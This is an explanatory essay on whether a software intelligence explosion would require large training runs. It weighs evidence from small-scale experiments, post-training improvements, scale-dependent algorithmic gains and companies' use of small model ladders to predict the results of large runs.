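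The critic's main point was that Josephson had answered a different question from the one that matters for an intelligence explosion. AI researchers need to use mostly small experiments to find methods that work in large models, but those methods don't have to work equally well in small ones. If a method's gain is 1.1 at one size, 1.2 at ten times the compute and 1.3 at a hundred times, researchers can extrapolate the trend. A gain that changes with size is a problem only when the change is hard to predict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) warns that this may happen, because improvements that help mainly in large runs can look modest in small ones.

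### How small is a small experiment?

In the same tests, the combined gain from LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention, which XLab classed as working at every size, was 3.48 in the model with 50 million weights but only 1.80 in the one with 110 million. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the team didn't always train them until they stopped improving, so the drop may come more from the set-up than from the methods. But a company that had tested only the smaller model would have expected almost twice the gain it got from the larger one.

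Tom Davidson had argued that researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithms had kept improving even though few companies could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is little compute beside a final training run but a vast amount by the standards of a few years ago. At 25 per cent utilisation, 100 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP in a week. That is 650 times the compute used to train the larger original transformer, and about a thirty-thousandth of a final run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

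This is a good argument that AI researchers would need a lot of compute for experiments, but a poor one that they would need large runs throughout. Josephson thought that such mid-sized experiments, together with theory and good judgement, were probably enough to identify promising compute-dependent methods without constant frontier runs. He is closer to his critics on this point than his claim about 99 per cent suggests.

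The case for large runs is stronger for checking discoveries than for making them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that validating a method at scale may often take much more compute than researchers first used. XLab's preprint quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who told Patel in February 2025 that his colleagues test ideas at larger and larger scales before adding those that still work to the final recipe. Dean hoped automation would make this process 100 times faster, but he didn't suggest skipping the larger experiments. The critic thought larger runs had helped verify the transformer and the other two methods, but that careful analysis of small runs could probably have done the same.

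The critic also admitted that these three methods aren't typical. Large advances are easier to notice, so researchers tend to find them early and in small models. They are also more likely to work across a wide range of model sizes. The methods that companies now keep secret may be much harder to predict from small tests, but outsiders can't check this.

Another commenter raised a problem that would remain even if every discovery came from a small model. If most methods bring larger gains in larger runs, some past progress in algorithms happened only because companies kept making their runs bigger. With a fixed stock of chips, runs could grow only by lasting longer or taking chips from other work. AI researchers might keep finding methods as easily as before, but each one would bring a smaller gain than the historical record suggests.

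## The case that no new large run is needed

A developer may be able to make a lot of progress by improving a model it already has, whereas the arguments so far mostly assume that a discovery has to go into a newly trained model. Some researchers also expect somebody to find a completely different learning algorithm, with which even the final training run would need little compute.

### Improving a model that already exists

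The easiest changes can make a model more capable without altering its weights. A user can ask the model to reason step by step, or a developer can connect it to tools such as a search engine or a calculator. A model that makes mistakes when it multiplies large numbers stops making them once it has a calculator. A program called a scaffold can also divide a task among several copies of the model and pass results between them.

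In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute such improvements were equivalent to at the time. They looked for cases in which a small model with an improvement beat a larger one without it, and compared their training compute. For example, a model with 6.7 billion weights that had learned to use tools beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain from tool use was at least 20.

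| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffold with several copies | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
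| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Learning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

These gains are large for the compute they take, but narrow. Twenty times as much pretraining makes a model better at almost everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other people's experiments and didn't know how large the combined gain from several improvements would be. Some of the gains also depend on earlier large runs, since step-by-step reasoning helps big models more than small ones and distillation needs a larger model to learn from.

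Developers can reduce the compute needed for inference, which means running a finished model. One method is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. If a company halves the compute needed to run an AI that does research, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips or let each one think for twice as long, though the saving doesn't in itself make any single answer better. These savings eventually run out because, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), nobody can store a weight in less than one bit or keep a chip busy more than 100 per cent of the time. By one estimate, the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. Byrnes thinks this happens mainly because developers distil ever better large models into small ones, in which case much of the saving depends on continued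 large runs.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that more efficient inference and better use of existing models could allow very fast progress without retraining from scratch, but it doesn't estimate how large these gains would be.

Further training changes a model's weights, and reinforcement learning in particular can make it much more capable. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained base as V3, which it had released a month earlier. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, reinforcement learning alone, in a trial version, raised the base model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, from about 16 per cent to more than 70. DeepSeek later reported that training R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 per cent of what V3 had taken.

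DeepSeek is unusually open about which of its releases share a pretrained base. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely disclose this, so a new version number may mean a new final training run or only new post-training. For example, outsiders often describe OpenAI's o3 as a reasoning version of GPT-4o, but they are inferring this.

Developers can even change a model's structure and keep its weights. A method called YaRN adapts attention layers trained on short texts so that they are a good starting point for training on long ones. In an example from a commenter under Byrnes's post, 2,000 further training steps extended the text a model could handle from about 4,000 word fragments to 128,000. This makes the model more capable, because it can now work with documents that were too long for it before.

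### What OpenAI Five lost by keeping its weights

A much longer attempt to reuse weights shows where the approach falls short. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months in which the game's publisher kept changing the rules and the team kept changing the network and its training. Starting again each time would have cost too much, so about every two weeks the team built a new network that made the same decisions as the old one and continued training from there. The team called this surgery. A new input, for instance, can begin with weights of zero, so that it has no effect until training changes them.

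OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019 after more than 20 "surgeries", changes to the model or its environment that let training continue without starting over. The team had moved the model to a new version of the game only eight days before the match, which would have been impossible if they had needed to retrain it from scratch.

The team then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final versions of the game, network and code. Rerun used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the 6.7 × 10²² that OpenAI Five had used. It won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it. Berner and colleagues say the training took two months, although the dates they give for the run are less than four weeks apart.

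OpenAI Five levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached, apparently because of its old weights. Those weights had adapted to earlier rules, networks and mistakes, and months of further training hadn't undone this. Nobody knows which of the old choices did the most harm, because Rerun changed them all at once.

The team could not have saved four fifths of its compute by skipping the first system, because it knew how to train Rerun only from what it had learned from OpenAI Five. Restarting training after each of 20 surgeries, at two months a time, would have made the project take 40 months, though the team admits it would then have made fewer changes. Surgery also gave it a highly skilled system on which to test new ideas at any time. AI researchers would likewise need a strong model to test methods whose effects don't show up in weak ones.

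A company could do the same with AI research, improving an existing model while the methods keep changing and training a new one from scratch once they settle. It would still need a large run at the end. But OpenAI Five beat the world champions before Rerun existed, so a model that hasn't been retrained from scratch may be good enough for a particular goal, such as automating the next stage of research. Outdated training might also limit a language model less than it limited a game-playing system, since facts and grammar change more slowly than the rules of Dota 2.

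### When reinforcement learning becomes a large run

Training an existing model further avoids a large run only if the added training is itself small. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. But a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining.

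In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. He used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. In the first, letting the finished model think for longer, with 100 times as much compute per answer, raises its AIME score from about 20 per cent to 80. In the second, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raises the score only from about 33 per cent to 66. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 would take roughly 10,000 times as much, which also fits a later chart for o3. The same improvement therefore takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute through reinforcement learning as through longer thinking.

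Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Pretraining compute grew about a hundredfold from one GPT generation to the next, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two earlier estimates suggest that this improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase in compute per answer, or three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning would need six tenfold increases in compute, or a millionfold, for the same gain.

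The first gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers started from such a small amount. If reinforcement learning grows from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 10 per cent, total training compute rises by only 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from scaling reinforcement learning. He thought more compute would then help mainly by letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone asks a question.

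Ord reached his estimate of a million by multiplying several rough figures, and most of the data come from a single mathematics contest. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so he had to work out the scale from the axis markings. More importantly for an intelligence explosion, he measured the returns to existing methods, while AI researchers would be looking for better ones.

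Part of Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does. In *Why don’t we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?*, Nottingham relays Daniel Paleka's reply that this information is worth more because the model learns from its own attempts at the task it will have to do.

Another reply is that developers can distil the results. A model thinks about a problem for a long time, a program checks the answer, and the developer trains the model to reach the same answer with less thinking. The improved model can then think for a long time from a better starting point. Byrnes lists this kind of distillation among the ways developers now produce better training data. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way in 2017, by searching many moves ahead and training its network to choose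 the moves the search favoured.

If this works for research, Ord's distinction between making a model more able and giving it more time becomes less important. Later models could also learn from the same solutions using little compute. But finding those solutions first requires long thinking, which uses a lot of compute, and the method works best where a computer can check the result, as in Go and much of mathematics. A business plan is much harder to check.

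### A learning algorithm that needs far less compute

Byrnes himself expects large runs to become unnecessary for another reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them, and that a different kind of AI will.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design fits into a fairly small genome, and much of the cortex consists of one structure repeated about 100 million times. People with essentially the same brain design as their distant ancestors invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has discovered yet. He thinks language models get almost all their ability by imitating human text, which brings quick results but makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would work things out for itself, as AlphaZero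 did when it taught itself chess and Go. He thinks it would take a lot of research to get such a system to human level, and little more to get it past that.

Byrnes guesses that such an AI could learn everything from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. A thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in about ten days at the 25 per cent utilisation assumed earlier. He thinks training would take a couple of weeks, and that zero to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. He reads AI 2027 as putting millions of person-years into the same gap. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford the final training run. The compute figure comes from his views about which calculations the brain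 performs, and other researchers disagree widely about how the cortex works.

Byrnes's 2026 analysis of language models is relevant to the small amount of research he expects. A new algorithm could reach nearly its full power soon after it first works if people usually find most of the available efficiency soon after they adopt an approach, but it would take much longer if they have to find thousands of small improvements. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. Dario Amodei has guessed that efficiency now improves about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years.

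Byrnes attributes much of the other progress to better data and to engineering for particular chips. For example, the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen roughly 600-fold since 2019, which he suggests might break down into a factor of six from cheaper hardware, eight from better data, five from learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering.

Byrnes calls his conclusion "a big 'if'" and says that he has never trained a language model. In an earlier version of the analysis, he estimated the gain from learning algorithms at three to five times, then raised it to ten after readers told him about methods he had missed. One reader counted more than 40 innovations, only six of which appeared in the study Byrnes relied on most. One of the study's authors replied that many of the newer innovations fell outside the period it covered.

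Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, the first AI of the new kind might come from a large run. Greenblatt argued in reply that inventors usually get a poor version of a technology before a good one. Long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, he said, somebody would have a version that needed perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Companies could run it in the data centres they had built for language models, and Greenblatt expects it would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before the gaming-card version arrived. He added that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet they took many years to develop.

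Another commenter supported Greenblatt by pointing out that evolution built the brain in small steps, each useful, so an incomplete copy should be useful too. Byrnes answered that an incomplete version might work, but until it was nearly finished it wouldn't do anything language models can't already do. He could be right, but only if every partial version looked unpromising even to companies that could give it a million times as much compute as a gaming card.

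People may also learn less efficiently than they seem to. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) points out that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent almost two decades learning about the world. Byrnes agreed that comparing those 30 hours with a self-driving car's training data was unfair, but said his argument relied instead on the many things that people can do and current AI can't.

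Greenblatt thinks there is about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10 per cent chance to a less extreme surprise, in which new methods suddenly bring at least two years' worth of progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

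## Whether improvements grow with the size of the run

Many of the examples so far assume that a method's compute-equivalent gain is the same on a small model as on a large one. But the gain from a scale-dependent improvement changes with the size of the run, so some past software progress may have happened only because companies trained larger models.

### Two curves that fall at different rates

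A model's loss can't reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss after training with C FLOP is a·C^(−α) with the old method and a′·C^(−α′) with the new one. The exponents α and α′ determine how quickly this part falls as runs grow.

The gain depends on how much compute, X, the old method needs to match a run of size C with the new one. The losses match when a·X^(−α) = a′·C^(−α′), which means that X = (a/a′)^(1/α) · C^(α′/α). Dividing X by C gives

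gain = (a/a′)^(1/α) · C^(α′/α − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C disappears from the formula and the gain is the same at every size. Otherwise, the gain grows with size if the new method has the larger exponent and shrinks if it has the smaller one. A shrinking gain eventually falls below 1, at which point the new method wastes compute.

Small differences between exponents matter a lot. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, the standard design for language models before the transformer. A transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute to halve its avoidable loss, while an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much. Each tenfold increase in the size of the run therefore multiplies the transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 2.4.

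Estimates of software progress usually don't account for the possibility that improvements grow with the size of the run. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that gains don't depend on scale and leaves testing that assumption to future work.

### The search for a missing factor of 220

Hans Gundlach and six colleagues, most of them at MIT, published *On the Origin* in November 2025 and have since revised it. They wanted to explain a result from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the eight-month doubling time given earlier. That result implied that training methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

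The team first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the method of encoding word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of 10. Other researchers' results suggested that methods the team hadn't tested would add less than another factor of 10. That left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

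The gains from these changes also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the team measured 7.9-fold. For the changes made after the transformer's invention, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares a predicted 3.5-fold gain with an actual 1.3-fold gain. XLab found no such overlap between its three methods, so the loss probably depends on which methods researchers combine. But if the 53 ideas in the earlier example overlapped as much as the post-transformer changes did, their combined gain would be only about 20-fold instead of a million-fold.

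The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million weights, and adjusted the learning rate as the models grew. It also built a "retro" transformer without four of the changes that developers had introduced since 2017. The modern and retro transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so those four changes were worth about the same at every size tested. The choice of optimiser also made little difference to the rate. But according to Forethought's summary, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew from about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 28 at 10¹⁷.

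A second scale-dependent improvement came from dividing compute differently between the model's size and its training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law implying that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow about threefold. Gundlach's team calculated that the two methods are about equally efficient near 10²⁰ FLOP, and that Chinchilla's is 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

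The revision changed several of the main results.

| Result | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM, at the higher of two loss levels | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| The same, at the lower loss level | 26 | 29 |
| The same, extrapolated to the typical run of 2017 | 91 | 77 |
| Gain from replacing the LSTM with a Kaplan-style transformer, extrapolated to 2023 | 725 | 352 |
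| Total gain from all methods, 2012–2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The abstract in the 2026 conference listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still gives 6,930. In both versions, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for almost 90 per cent of the total gain, measured in doublings. These two changes depend on scale, unlike most of the methods the team tested.

### How far the trend can stretch

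Forethought's two values for the transformer show how an extrapolation works. The gain rises 4.7-fold, from 6 to 28, when compute rises 100-fold, so the power of C in the formula is log 4.7 divided by log 100, or about 0.33. Another 100-fold increase in compute, to 10¹⁹ FLOP, would multiply the gain by 4.7 again, to about 130.

That number could easily be wrong. It relies on a line through only two points, with no other data to check the line against. The exponents in the revised paper also give a power of 0.39 instead of 0.33, which would put the gain at about 170. Other researchers estimated much lower gains. XLab's estimate was at most 50 at about this size, and Epoch AI's estimate for the transformer was 60.

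The gap could also be partly due to poorly tuned LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but hardly any time learning how to train large LSTMs. When Gundlach's team switched off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of a network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. The team accepts that better settings might narrow the gap or even change how it grows.

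The estimates for 2023 extrapolate the trend much further. The team's largest transformer run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, while the total of 3,360 applies to runs about 65,000 times as large. If the true gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller than measured, the total would fall to 485, and if it were 25 per cent larger, the total would rise to 35,860, more than the 22,000 that the team set out to explain.

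The team used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the size of a 2023 training run, based on the trend for notable models in general. GPT-4 took about 1,600 times as much compute. If the transformer's gains keep growing up to that scale, they are even larger in the largest runs, but the evidence there is correspondingly weaker.

### Progress at a fixed size

Software has improved more slowly at a fixed run size than in ever larger runs, but it's hard to tell by how much. Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, when runs were growing, with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Those figures correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months.

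The sources assign the 155-fold gain to different years, which is a problem for the comparison. Gundlach's post *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* applies it to the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. That gives a doubling time of 18 months at a fixed size, compared with 10 or 11 months with growing runs, depending on the version of the paper. Starting the count in 2017 makes progress look faster because the transformer arrived that year, so its whole gain falls into a shorter period. In one place, the original paper also gives the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP as only 20-fold. The trend from the worked example implies that the transformer alone gave a gain of about 60-fold at that size, so 155-fold fits the rest of the evidence better.

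According to Cunningham and colleagues, the same research shows yearly gains of 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier, or doubling times of about 20 and 9 months. By all these figures, progress at a fixed size was between 1.6 and 2.3 times slower than at the frontier.

Much of the difference comes from how researchers measure progress. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year and changes only the size of the run, making it 4.2 times as large each year. Its methods will appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when researchers compare the model with an LSTM of equal compute, because the transformer's advantage grows with size, but will show no improvement when they compare it with the previous year's transformer.

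The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some independent evidence about small models. Since 2024, participants have competed to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach estimates from the records that efficiency at this size rose about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, with similar gains in a model 12 times as large. He finds it suspicious that this rate almost exactly matches his figure from the paper. But for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the paper's experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun trend implies a 6.77-fold gain.

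One explanation is that the paper missed useful methods, so small models have improved faster than it claims. But some speedrun tricks probably work only at one size. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some winning entries are unlikely to scale.

### Mixture-of-experts, data and reinforcement learning

*On the Origin* gives mixture-of-experts a constant gain of 2, which may be far too low. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain over an ordinary transformer keeps growing with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20 at 10²⁰. These estimates of the gain's size are inconsistent, since the larger one is for the smaller run. Replacing 2 with 7 raises the total for 2023 from 3,360 to about 11,800, and scale-dependent methods then account for about 97 per cent of it.

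Removing poor text from the training data helps small runs but may not help large ones. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that the benefit shrinks as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A likely reason is that small runs need little text, so developers can use only the best.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy's recreations of GPT-2 show a similar pattern. Gundlach estimates that newer data let Karpathy match the smallest GPT-2 on a test of common sense with about a tenth as much text, but that he needed about a quarter to a third as much to match the largest. Some of this difference may come from how OpenAI trained the originals, since it probably repeated the same text many times and trained the smallest model for longer than was efficient.

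Nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with scale. One reason to expect them to grow is that training can reinforce only attempts that succeed, so a model that solves one problem in a million has almost nothing to learn from, unlike one that solves one in ten. Forethought also mentions several studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones.

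It would be difficult to test cleanly whether the gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, any of which could affect the result. Its main value is probably in making models better at tasks they didn't practise, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. Forethought thinks the gains rather likely depend strongly on scale but calls the evidence inconclusive. This gap in the evidence is serious because reinforcement learning has probably produced the largest single improvement in AI performance in recent years, and all the formulas above concern pretraining loss.

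### A growing gain can still be visible in small runs

Josephson's critic argued that researchers can often use small runs to predict how a method's gain will change in larger ones. The table uses four hypothetical methods, three of which follow the formula, to show when this works.

| Method | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | Final run, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain grows steadily | 1.30 | 1.46 | 1.64 | 2.5 |
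| Gain shrinks steadily | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| Harmful at first, then useful | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| No effect until a sudden jump | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

A company that ran only the smallest test would adopt the method with the shrinking gain and reject the one that starts out harmful. Three small tests would correct both mistakes if the trends continue, but discovering the sudden jump requires a large run.

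The transformer is an exception to the warning in *On the Origin* that methods whose gains grow with scale may look modest in small models. Even at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 could perform in a few seconds, it gave about a sixfold gain, more than any other change the team tested. Chinchilla's correction of Kaplan's recipe supports the warning better, because the recipe came from runs that were too small. But later studies traced part of the error to how Kaplan's team counted weights and adjusted the learning rate, and more careful small experiments could have avoided that part.

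Gains that grow with the size of the run would help a company that planned to search with small models and then train one large one, because its final run would improve by more than its tests had shown. If the gain from each idea doubled between the test and the final run, the combined gain from ten successful ideas would be about 1,000 times as large as expected, assuming the ideas didn't overlap.

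### Two conclusions about an intelligence explosion

Past progress came while training runs were growing, so it may be a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion. Forethought argues that this could make an explosion more or less likely than people thought.

The pessimistic argument is that if software doubled only every 13 or 18 months at a fixed run size, AI researchers have to speed up a slower process than the usual eight-month figure implies. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

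They also suggest that the historical pattern may reflect what people chose to look for. Companies expected to have several times as much compute every year, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that would work well in larger runs. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have reason to look for methods suited to the runs those chips could support, and there may be more such methods than the record suggests.

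Forethought's argument that an explosion is more likely assumes that each new size of run makes a new set of improvements possible. A larger gain is easier to notice, so finding it takes less research taste. If nobody had discovered the transformer, Forethought says, even a badly built one trained with today's compute might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and somebody would soon notice. People have also had less time to look for the improvements that became possible most recently. If AI took over research at a company that had just begun to train much larger models, it might find improvements that nobody could have found before. An explosion that began when the largest runs used 10³² FLOP could be very different from one that began at 10²⁷.

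The pessimistic argument has better evidence, because researchers have at least roughly measured progress at a fixed size. The optimistic argument is mainly a reason to rely less on past progress as a guide, and nobody knows how much improvement a newly opened pool contains. Forethought supports it by noting that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet can do many things other primates' brains can't. But that shows that a larger brain helps, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep enlarging its models.

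A larger final run could increase the gains from improvements a little. A company that had 870,000 research chips, OpenAI's estimated total, and normally used 200,000 for its final run could make that run almost nine times as large by using all of them for twice as long. If a method's gain grew as fast as the transformer's, the larger run would multiply it by about 2.3.

Better software might also partly replace the missing chips. Suppose cleaner data make every run, whether transformer or LSTM, perform as if it had ten times the compute. By the formula, the transformer's gain over the LSTM would then grow by a factor of 2.4, just as it would in a run ten times as large. If other scale-dependent methods behave this way, AI researchers could get some of the gains from those methods by improving other parts of the software. They couldn't do so in the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues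 describe, where the gains depend only on physical compute.

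## Whether small runs can predict large ones

Several companies have published how they use small runs to predict large ones, and how close their predictions came.

### A ladder of models

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built a "ladder" of smaller versions of Beam before training the full model. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights, of which only 23 billion are active for each word fragment. The smaller versions had between 0.3 and 6 billion active weights. Within any one test, they all had similar proportions and were trained on the same amount of text per active weight.

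Reflection tested each proposed change to the recipe in these steps.

1. Train the current recipe on each rung and fit a curve to the results, L = aCᵇ + c. Here L is the loss, C is the compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove.
2. Train the changed recipe on the same rungs.
3. Use the curve to calculate the changed recipe's compute-equivalent gain on each rung.
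4. Keep the change if it helps reliably from rung to rung and doesn't make training less stable or test scores worse.
5. From time to time, combine many changes, train the next larger model and compare its loss with the prediction. If they agree, the combined recipe becomes the new baseline.

The fifth step catches ideas that work separately but clash when combined, long before the final run.

Reflection reports that Beam's loss matched its prediction, but the jump from the largest test model to Beam was fairly small. If each test model was trained on as much text per active weight as Beam, compute grows with the square of the number of active weights, and the largest test model used about a fifteenth of Beam's compute. Reflection learned little from models with fewer than 0.5 billion active weights, which by the same estimate used about a two-thousandth of Beam's compute or less. Beam's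 pretraining itself took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Reflection also found that it couldn't trust a gain of less than 5 per cent, because two runs of the same recipe with different random starting points differ by about that much. To find smaller gains, a company would have to repeat its tests many times.

Small runs can also mislead because they need less text. Beam trained on its computer code an average of 2.3 times, but a small model trained on the same collection might never repeat a page. Reflection therefore shrank the collection for each rung in proportion to the length of the run. A model that trained on a tenth as much text drew it from a tenth of each source, so it repeated pages about as often as Beam would. This partly addresses the problem that filtered data look better in small runs than in large ones.

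A curve that fits small runs well can still mispredict large ones. In this made-up example, two curves agree almost perfectly on three small runs, but the unavoidable part of the loss is 1.6 in one and 1.7 in the other.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss if 1.6 is unavoidable | Loss if 1.7 is unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.600 | 2.600 |
| 10²¹ | 2.394 | 2.391 |
| 10²² | 2.231 | 2.231 |
| 10²⁴ (predicted) | 1.998 | 2.013 |

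The predictions differ by less than 1 per cent, but that difference is equivalent to using about 1.45 times as much compute, because the first curve reaches a loss of 2.013 with only 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Most single discoveries bring a smaller gain than that. Comparing two recipes is safer than predicting the loss of one, because an error in estimating the unavoidable loss affects both predictions in much the same way.

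Microsoft built a similar ladder for a model that it trained on 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the apparent benefits of new methods and data often diminish as compute grows, so the company tests everything at several sizes. The company also measures gains by training time. One version of mixture-of-experts had a gain of 1.03 when measured in FLOP but only 0.82 in hours, because the chips ran it less efficiently.

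### Settings that carry over to larger models

A ladder works only if each model on it has suitable hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The best learning rate depends on the model's size, and a final run is too expensive to repeat ten times to compare values.

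µTransfer, which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets developers tune these settings on a small model and use them on a much wider one without tuning again, as *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) recounts. In a wider network, each unit adds up more inputs, and a training step tends to move the weights on those inputs in ways that reinforce each other. With the same learning rate, a unit with 32 times as many inputs would change its output about 32 times as much. µTransfer therefore divides the learning rate for the inner layers by 32 and makes matching adjustments to the starting weights and the output layer. The best setting for the small model then stays close to the best for the large one.

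Yang's team tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million weights, then used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published model of that size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the pretraining.

Large runs differ from small ones in more than width, so companies also fit curves to the settings themselves. Reflection's formula lowers the learning rate by about a fifth when the amount of training text doubles, and doubles the rate when the model processes four times as much text per step. Reflection took both rules from earlier research, but used its own experiments on the lower rungs to work out how the learning rate should change with model size, so the settings for Beam were extrapolations too.

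### GPT-4, training data and an AI researcher

The best-known successful prediction is still the one for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss on its private code shortly after the run started, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute implies that the largest of those models took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to what the small test in the opening example used.

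OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems in the HumanEval test by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the average logarithm of the success rate for each group. The published chart shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

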